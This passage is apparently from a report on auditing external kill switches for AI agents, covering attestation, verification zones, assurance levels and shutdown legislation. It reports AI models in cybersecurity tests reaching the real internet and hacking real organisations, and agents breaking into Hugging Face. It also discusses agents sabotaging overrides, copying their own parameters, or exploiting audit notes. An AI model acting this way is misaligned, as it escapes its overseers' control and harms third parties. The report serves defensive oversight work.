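The alternative is to send inspectors. Companies and governments resist this because full access would expose their secrets, and because nobody can understand millions of lines of code during a visit. Mittelsteadt addresses the same objection in arms control in a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He proposes dividing a system into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay closed. Inspectors would assume that anything in a quarantine zone may contain AI.

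On a military drone, for example, the subsystem that releases weapons would be a verification zone, while fuel management could stay closed. Inspectors look for AI in the weapons subsystem and trace where its instructions come from. If any come from a quarantine zone, the inspectors can't confirm that a human controls the weapons. A small program called a checkpoint, placed between the two zones, can let through only certain instructions, such as coordinates from a navigation AI, and block any order to fire. Most of the inspection then consists of reading that program.

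This suits the stop controller well. The controller, the gate and the contactor would form the verification zone, and the company could keep the model's parameters private. The auditor would list everything that can send instructions into the zone, including the button, the clock, the administrator's console and the server that delivers updates. If the agent can write to the update server, an instruction can reach the controller from a quarantine zone, and the inspection fails.

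The method works only if the parts can be separated, and Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing systems are too interconnected and would need redesigning. An easier first check is to look for specialised AI chips in the subsystem, but ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly. An AI cluster is full of specialised chips, so this check could at most show that the controller's own machine has none.

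An inspection also gives only brief certainty, because someone can change the software as soon as the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt suggests storing a hash of the inspected code and comparing it with a fresh one later, or fitting a device that broadcasts new hashes at intervals. If the inspected machine calculates the later hash alone, altered software can return the old hash, so the auditor needs either a separate device or the kind of security chip that attestation uses.

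### MIRI's design for parties that don't trust each other

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes a design that doesn't depend on a chip both sides trust. Cankaya wrote it for an agreement between rival states that each assume the other may cheat.

Devices called network taps copy the traffic of the AI servers and calculate hashes of it. The verifier receives only the signed hashes, while the owner keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to computers with no outside connection. The owner can't substitute other data, because its hash would be different. The computers rerun the workload and compare the result with the record. Only a result in an agreed form leaves the facility, such as confirmation that the model was on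 the permitted list.

Sampling works because a cheater has to escape every check to stay hidden. If one workload in 10,000 breaks the rules, examining 30,000 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one, and Cankaya expects the system to screen millions a day. For the stop controller, a tap on the agent's outgoing connection could show whether the agent sent anything after a stop order. Re-running the workload could also show which model produced the output, which attestation of the controller can't do. But all of this evidence arrives too late to stop the violation it reveals.

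A mismatch may come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a single bit. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance how they would investigate one, because otherwise a cheat could blame the equipment, or an innocent fault could end the agreement. An attacker can also rehearse on a copy of the equipment. The paper is a working draft in which Cankaya invites readers to find mistakes, and its cost figure is a target.

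| Method | Cost | Intrusiveness | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Low per check once the company has reproducible builds | Low: hashes leave the site, though the auditor also needs the source code | Faulty code, other paths, changes after start-up, forged statements |
| Verification zones | Inspectors' time on each visit, and possibly a redesign | Moderate: inspectors read the code of selected subsystems | Hidden connections into the zone, and changes after the visit |
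| Search for AI chips | Low | Low: inspectors look at hardware without reading code | AI on ordinary processors |
| MIRI's taps and re-running | Target of under 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally under 1% | High on site, with guards and sensors, but the data stays in the facility | Workloads that avoid the taps, and rare violations outside the sample |

For a single company's stop controller, attestation and one inspection of a small zone are probably enough. MIRI's design makes more sense when the owner has both a strong motive to cheat and the resources of a state.

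### The test environments that were online

Four AI companies used Irregular, a contractor in Tel Aviv, to test how well their models could attack computer systems. The companies relied on the tests being confined to simulated networks, but in 2026 they learned that the models could reach the internet and had got into the systems of real organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest early account. Anthropic told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines in Irregular's environment were connected to the internet, which neither company knew until Anthropic searched its records in late July. OpenAI (2026) describes the same mismatch in its own tests with Irregular, which were supposed to be isolated.

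Meta and Google gave their accounts to the press. According to Reuters (2026), Meta said an error by its testing partner had given its model unintended access. Google did not confirm a case from May until September, after a newspaper had reported it. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had not needed to announce the case because its safety checks had worked as intended.

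The four competing companies shared a supplier for this boundary, and its mistake affected them all. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the disclosures to the same underlying issue in a single test scenario, where a fictional company's name happened to match a real web address. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that its three incidents occurred in three different scenarios. The two companies may be using "scenario" differently, but an auditor would want to know how many environments were online. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes a critic of Irregular's account who complained that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

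Software attestation probably wouldn't have helped, since neither company's account suggests that anyone had altered the programs. Watching the models would have been a slow way to find the fault. Anthropic traced the incidents to six of 141,006 runs, and at that rate someone would have had to watch about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an incident. Trying to load a public web page from inside the environment would have revealed the open connection in seconds. Anthropic lists carefully validating every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

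Anthropic also had difficulty establishing afterwards which tests had been online. In September it reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed because it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. In July Anthropic had attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, but it now judged that the models had been reckless and had disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

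In a separate case, Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately connected its test to the internet. According to OpenAI, the instructions told the models which networks they could attack but didn't explain how the models could use the internet. An auditor who compared that environment with its design would have found no difference. The weakness was in the design, which relied on the models to stay within limits that nobody had fully stated.

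Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has since blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. This is the fail-safe choice, because if someone forgets a setting, the connection stays closed. The company still has to test the block from inside the clusters and check that its contractors have done the same.

### Changes that void an earlier finding

Change control means that nobody alters a system without recording the change and deciding which checks to repeat. Davis and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which flew with control software that had been updated without adequate review. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

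A company that updates its AI service every week can't repeat the whole audit each time. Instead, the auditor can list what each finding depends on, with hashes where possible, so that a change voids only the findings that depend on what changed.

| Change | Finding it voids | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Code of the controller or gate, or the compiler | The proof, the expected hashes and the software drills | Build, proof check and drill, before release |
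| A timeout, grace period or default network rule | The time to stop, and the claim that faults stop the agent | Reading of live values, and disconnection tests |
| New model, or further training of the old one | Results on obedience and on the classifier's misses, and any claim that the agent is unable to defeat the override | Tests by people looking for ways round the override |
| New tool or credential for the agent | The claim that every action passes through the gate | List of connections, and a revocation drill |
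| New network route, server or contractor | The claims that the boundary is closed and that channel B controls the right machines | Connection attempts from inside, and a power drill |

Findings about simple overrides stay valid the longest. A stop button wired directly to the contactor depends on very little that changes from week to week, so a finding about it can remain valid long after a finding about revocation software is out of date.

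Sometimes the fault comes to light only after the audit. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether a testing company that discovers a configuration error three months later could tell a customer which runs were affected. The company would need a record of each run's software version, configuration, approver and any changes. Anthropic's overlooked transcripts show how difficult it is to reconstruct this information without such a record.

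A finding can also become outdated when nobody has changed the system. Irregular points out that people keep registering new web addresses, so a fictional company's name that was safe when engineers chose it may belong to a real company by the time of the test. It now wants to recheck each environment before every run. Auditors could not detect such a problem from a log of internal changes, which is one reason for audit schemes to put an expiry date on their findings.

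## Auditors, access and what the law requires

Nearly every check on an override needs something only the company can provide, such as source code, a test cluster, or permission to press the stop button during real work. Where no law or contract requires access, the company decides how much to give. An auditor therefore needs to know the minimum access an audit needs, both to ask for it and to recognise audits that had less.

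### How much access each claim needs

Auditors can have roughly four levels of access. With access to outputs only, an auditor sends the agent requests and reads its replies, as any customer can. The next level adds documents, such as design files and incident records, and interviews with engineers. With partial access to internals, the auditor also gets selected code, settings and logs, and a test cluster to experiment on. Full access adds the live machines and network, and the model's parameters.

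| Claim about the stop controller | Least access that can support it | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Faults of the override lead to the safe state | Partial internals: a test cluster and the live settings | Engineers can describe what happens when a link breaks, but someone has to break it to confirm the description |
| The override's logic is correct | Partial internals: the code and proof for the controller and gate | A design document doesn't reveal mistakes in the code |
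| The override still works today | Live machines: a drill at a time the auditor picks, with the original logs | A drill on a test cluster doesn't move the live contactor |
| One cause cannot disable all channels | Live machines and network, maintenance records and staff | Diagrams often leave out shared cables and accounts |
| The thing examined is the thing running | Live machines: one visit, then attestation and connection tests | The company may run different code from the code it handed over |

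An auditor who can see only the system's outputs can't establish any of these claims. Typing "stop" into the agent's chat window tests only whether the model complies, because the message never reaches the stop controller.

None of the rows requires access to the model's parameters, which are usually the company's most valuable secret. But if the override is trained into the model, even an auditor who has every parameter can't yet show that the model will always obey.

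The common-cause claim is the hardest to set an audit scope for, because nobody knows in advance what the channels share. For example, channel A's identity service may run under a cloud account that can also reprogram channel B's power unit, and the auditor then has to find out who controls that account. The access agreement should let the auditor trace a dependency wherever it leads.

A company may still refuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as established practice in financial auditing allows. If the company won't permit a surprise drill, the auditor would report that nobody has shown that the override currently works. Omitting this would give readers a better impression than the evidence supports.

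### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit of an AI company. The last column of the table applies their criteria to the stop controller.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can miss | What it could establish about the stop controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outputs from several versions of the model, some documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | That the company has described an override, and how often a classifier misses test samples |
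| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial internals, sample logs, incident records, interviews | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | Its fault behaviour and logic, and a snapshot of the rest |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full internals and authority to examine any system | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | All five claims, kept up to date |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; surprise inspections, hardware attestation, several separate teams | Completely new methods of evasion | All five claims, even if the company tries to cheat |

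The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An AAL-1 audit would barely examine the override, so a company could truthfully announce that it had passed an audit at the recommended minimum even if no outsider had ever looked at the contactor.

AAL-2 is the lowest level that could cover an override. At that level, auditors verify most or all of the company's safety case. They have to check the stop controller if the safety case relies on it, but they may never examine it if the company leaves it out, so the contract should name the override.

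In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible, but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They were writing about audits of whole companies. Attestation and a surprise drill are already possible for a single controller, and an auditor could add both to an AAL-2 audit. The auditor's report should describe this as AAL-2 with two additions, because neither addition would cover the rest of the company.

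The paper estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. It describes these figures as very uncertain. Some of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if demand for audits grew. That is a reason for caution about how much auditing the paper recommends, but the paper is also the source of the table's unflattering column on what each level of audit misses.

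Their most useful warning for an override is about what they call portfolio blindness. A company runs many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor may confirm that the stop controller works on the cluster serving customers while the company's most capable unreleased agent runs on another cluster with no controller. The finding would be true, but it would not apply to the whole company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test, so an audit restricted to public products would not have included them.

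### How independent the assessor has to be

Under IEC 61508, how independent the assessor must be depends on how reliable the override must be. The standard defines three degrees of independence. An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment but may belong to the department that did it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation has its own management and resources.

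| Required level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Person |
| SIL 2 | Person or department |
| SIL 3 | Department or organisation |
| SIL 4 | Organisation |

For SIL 2 and SIL 3, the choice of assessor depends on how complex and novel the design is and on the company's experience with similar designs. With two channels and a beta factor of 10%, the stop controller is just inside SIL 3. Almost nobody has experience with such controllers, so the standard's criteria point to an independent organisation.

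This rule only partly applies to AI. It protects against engineers who overlook their own mistakes, and a large company can sometimes meet even the strictest requirement by using assessors from a separate division. That may be enough for a pump maker whose customers can inspect the pump, but people outside an AI company can't inspect its override, so they have good reason to want an assessor from outside the company.

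An outside assessor may still depend on the company for money and access. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the work continues, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Even without threats, this pressure may lead an auditor with one large client to describe a failed drill as an "opportunity for improvement".

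Brundage and colleagues would tighten the rules as the assurance level rises. At AAL-1, auditors would declare their conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they would also need income from several sources and have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, the company under audit would no longer pay them. The paper also proposes an oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of US public companies, with the power to revoke auditors' accreditation.

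California has begun to build something similar. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026, provides for a state commission to set standards for AI audits. The commission would develop procedures for suspending or removing registered auditors and criteria for designating qualified ones as "independent verification organizations", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In November, a panel advising Newsom suggested that state officials could also assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

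Assigning auditors would remove much of the soft pressure, but it works only if there are enough competent ones. When the same committee considered an annual audit requirement for another bill in 2025, it proposed delaying the requirement until 2030 because the industry was so young. An auditor of overrides also needs experience with relays, networks and proofs, which people who test language models often lack. Firms that certify railway and process-plant equipment already have some of that experience and could do that part of the work.

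### The standard for conventional functions that supervise AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety, is the closest thing to an international standard for an external override. Its control measures include a supervision function that keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits, and mechanisms for detecting when to switch away from the AI component.

According to the report, mature functional-safety standards don't currently deal with AI, and some forbid it. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to put a learned classifier inside a safety function. It matters much less for the stop controller, which contains no AI, so an assessor can already apply IEC 61508 to it.

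The technical report provides information and sets no requirements, so a company can't be said to comply with it. Its definition of harm covers injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. An agent that steals a database may cause none of these, but preventing such theft is one of the main reasons to have channel A. An auditor who uses the report's method therefore has to state separately which harms the override should prevent.

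ISO and IEC have been developing a successor to the 2024 report, the TS 22440 series, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Unlike the report, a technical specification can contain requirements that an auditor could check. The series was still in draft in 2025, so an auditor should confirm which parts have been published before citing it.

### What the laws and bills require

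To make an override auditable, a law would have to require that it exists, that someone tests it before an emergency, and that someone other than the company checks the result. The table compares texts from the European Union, the US Congress and California on these points.

| Text | Status | Must a stop capability exist? | Must anyone test it before an incident? | Who verifies it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
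| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk systems, where appropriate | General tests before sale, with no separate stop drill | Usually the provider; outside bodies for some systems |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In a House committee | Yes, for the largest companies | No | Homeland Security, after a shutdown order |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In a House committee; one sponsor is revising it | Not among its reported duties | Not among its reported duties | Independent organisations review the company's safety work in general |
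| California SB 53 | Law, signed in 2025 | No | No | Nobody |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, for models the company controlled | No separate drill | Outside auditors |
| California panel, November 2026 | Recommendations only | Yes | Yes, companies would demonstrate a shutdown | Probably licensed verification organisations |

The EU AI Act comes closest to the language of functional safety. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". High-risk systems include those used for listed purposes, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, and those built into regulated products such as machinery. An amending law in 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. A general-purpose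 agent that writes code may fall into neither group, however capable it is.

California's two AI safety bills differ on whether companies must be able to shut down their models. SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to turn off the AI models they directly control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026). Newsom vetoed it, citing the risk to innovation and the possibility that smaller models, which the bill exempted, could also be dangerous. Its successor, SB 53, relies on disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), notes that the bill didn't require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down a model.

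Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). The law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and manage safety incidents, and to report critical incidents to the state. Illinois and New York have similar laws, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). These laws may differ on audits and shutdown, so a company that complies with SB 53 may not comply with Illinois's SB 315.

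The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the largest models to write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing new obligations on third-party audits. A federal law without a stop requirement could therefore prevent California from having third parties audit compliance with one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, is reworking it to override only weaker state laws and may proceed without her Republican co-sponsor.

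### A shutdown law without a test

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) is the most detailed of the American texts on stopping an AI system. It would apply to companies that offer others a system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

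The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's parameters and records, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, remote data, on-site inspection or other forensic review.

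The bill therefore provides for an audit of the stop only after someone has needed it and requires no test beforehand. This matters for software that changes often. If one weekly update in 200 silently disables channel A, there is a 23% chance that the channel no longer works after a year without tests, in which case Homeland Security would discover the failure during an emergency.

The penalties do little to encourage earlier tests. A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking the required ability, or $20 million a day for failing to carry out an order. But a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never runs a drill won't discover a broken revocation routine until an order arrives. If it then repairs the routine within 30 days, it may owe nothing for the failed stop. As written, the exception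 rewards companies for not testing, though a court might read it more narrowly.

The definition of an incident creates another gap, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". If an agent sabotaged the stop controller during a shutdown drill, the company would apparently have no duty to report it, although few events would be more informative for regulators. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because that breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released.

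Homeland Security could fix some of this without Congress. The bill requires the department to write the detailed rules, and it could argue that nobody can maintain an ability without testing it. It could also use its investigative powers before an incident, or include drills in the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish. An explicit requirement in the bill would be safer, since a company could challenge a rule that goes beyond the text.

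Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast, which mentioned no amendment, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### California's proposal to demonstrate shutdown

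The panel's recommendations of November 2026 come closest to requiring a proof test. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they would require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut down models in an emergency. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting models down and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

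Licensed verification organisations would turn state standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models, and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Unredacted findings would matter a great deal when auditing an override, because a company that could edit them might leave out its failed drills.

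A company could satisfy the word "demonstrate" by stopping one idle agent in front of an official on a quiet day of its choosing. A single clean test would also be very weak evidence of reliability. A useful law would require a realistic drill at a time the auditor chooses, repeated after relevant changes. A badly specified demonstration would be a good example of what the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) calls "regulatory theater", which the panel's report aims to keep audits from becoming.

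The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts on them. Xavier Becerra, who was elected governor in November, has promised to work quickly with lawmakers to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### Who should hold the switch

Much of the political argument concerns who may order an AI system stopped. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

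Neither H.R. 9917 nor the Californian panel would let officials stop an AI system themselves. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that under the federal bill, the company would carry out the order and Homeland Security would have no direct access to its servers. This makes engineering sense, because a remote link from a government office to every stop controller would create a new way into each of them. The link would also be a common cause of failure, since one intruder or one mistaken command could halt several companies at once, along with any hospitals and banks that relied on them.

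The case against leaving the decision to the company is that it loses money whenever it stops its agent. Its managers may wait for more evidence while competitors keep running, and a government order could overcome that reluctance. But the order would be slow, and an agent can do a great deal in the meantime. Under H.R. 9917, a company would have 15 days to report an incident, and Homeland Security would have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence before acting. A government order is therefore best used against a company that refuses to stop its agent, while the company's own staff and equipment have to carry out the 60-second stop.

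Critics can also reasonably fear that an official could use this power to threaten a company for political reasons. Even a brief shutdown might cost the company customers. Both proposals leave an order in force while the company challenges it, which is sensible in a real emergency but could lose the company money over a false alarm. The Californian version would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. H.R. 9917 requires a response proportionate to the incident, but the incident must already have occurred. California's threshold seems better suited to a safety override, which should take effect before the harm.

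An auditor has to test whichever arrangement the law adopts, but doesn't have to settle this dispute. If an order can come from Homeland Security, the path from its office to the contactor is part of the override. The night operator needs a way to tell a genuine order from a forged one, because obeying a forgery causes a spurious trip and dismissing a real order as a prank defeats both channels. Some drills should therefore begin with a call from the agency.

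### Copies outside the company's reach

A company's shutdown switch can stop only the copies of a model that the company controls. A model's parameters are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. SB 1047 therefore limited its shutdown duty to models under the company's direct control.

Some developers deliberately give out copies of their models. Brundage and colleagues mention companies that transfer custom models to data centres run by their customers, where neither channel A nor channel B might reach them. Other developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. H.R. 9917 applies to companies that offer a system through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar, so a developer that only published parameters might fall outside it. Homeland Security would have to consider how companies release parameters when it updated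 the definitions.

The switch may no longer be enough by the time anyone reports that a model has been stolen or has copied itself. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have lost AI research secrets to theft, and point out that a thief can run stolen parameters without the original safeguards. The agent might also copy itself, and H.R. 9917 counts a model's unauthorised access to its own parameters as a loss of control.

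Kill switches can be useful, although opponents sometimes conclude that they are futile. A frontier model needs many specialised chips, and most of its work at any moment probably takes place on servers that the company or its cloud provider can turn off. But an auditor shouldn't certify that "the model can be stopped". A defensible finding would cover only the copies on a named list of servers, and would rest partly on the company's protection against copying. The auditor would need to know every place that stores the parameters, who can read them there, and whether an outgoing transfer large enough to contain them would trigger an alarm.

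The company can extend expiring permissions to copies of the model that customers run. It can encrypt the parameters and have the customer's servers request a new key every hour, so that the model stops when the company withholds the key. This is useful against an honest customer's runaway agent but does little against someone who has already extracted the decrypted file.

### What deep access costs

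Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see. A thief could steal code or parameters from an auditor's laptop, and an auditor who works for several competitors might carry ideas between them. The law also imposes some restrictions. Privacy law may cover the training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals on the auditor's staff from seeing certain material.

In a merger, a small "clean team" may examine the other company's secrets on isolated machines while its colleagues see only the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI audits, such as on-site work, monitored devices, and different auditors for different parts of the system. Sealed hardware could let an auditor test a model without seeing its parameters or revealing the tests to the company. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only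 on small models that weren't in commercial use.

An override audit avoids the worst of these problems because the model can stay closed, but it produces a sensitive document. The auditor's notes list every way around the stop controller that the company hasn't yet fixed, along with the dates of future drills. An intruder could use these notes, and so might the agent, which may be able to search the company's files. The auditor and the company should therefore keep the full report on a system the agent can't read, and publish a version that gives the conclusions but leaves out the unfixed weaknesses.
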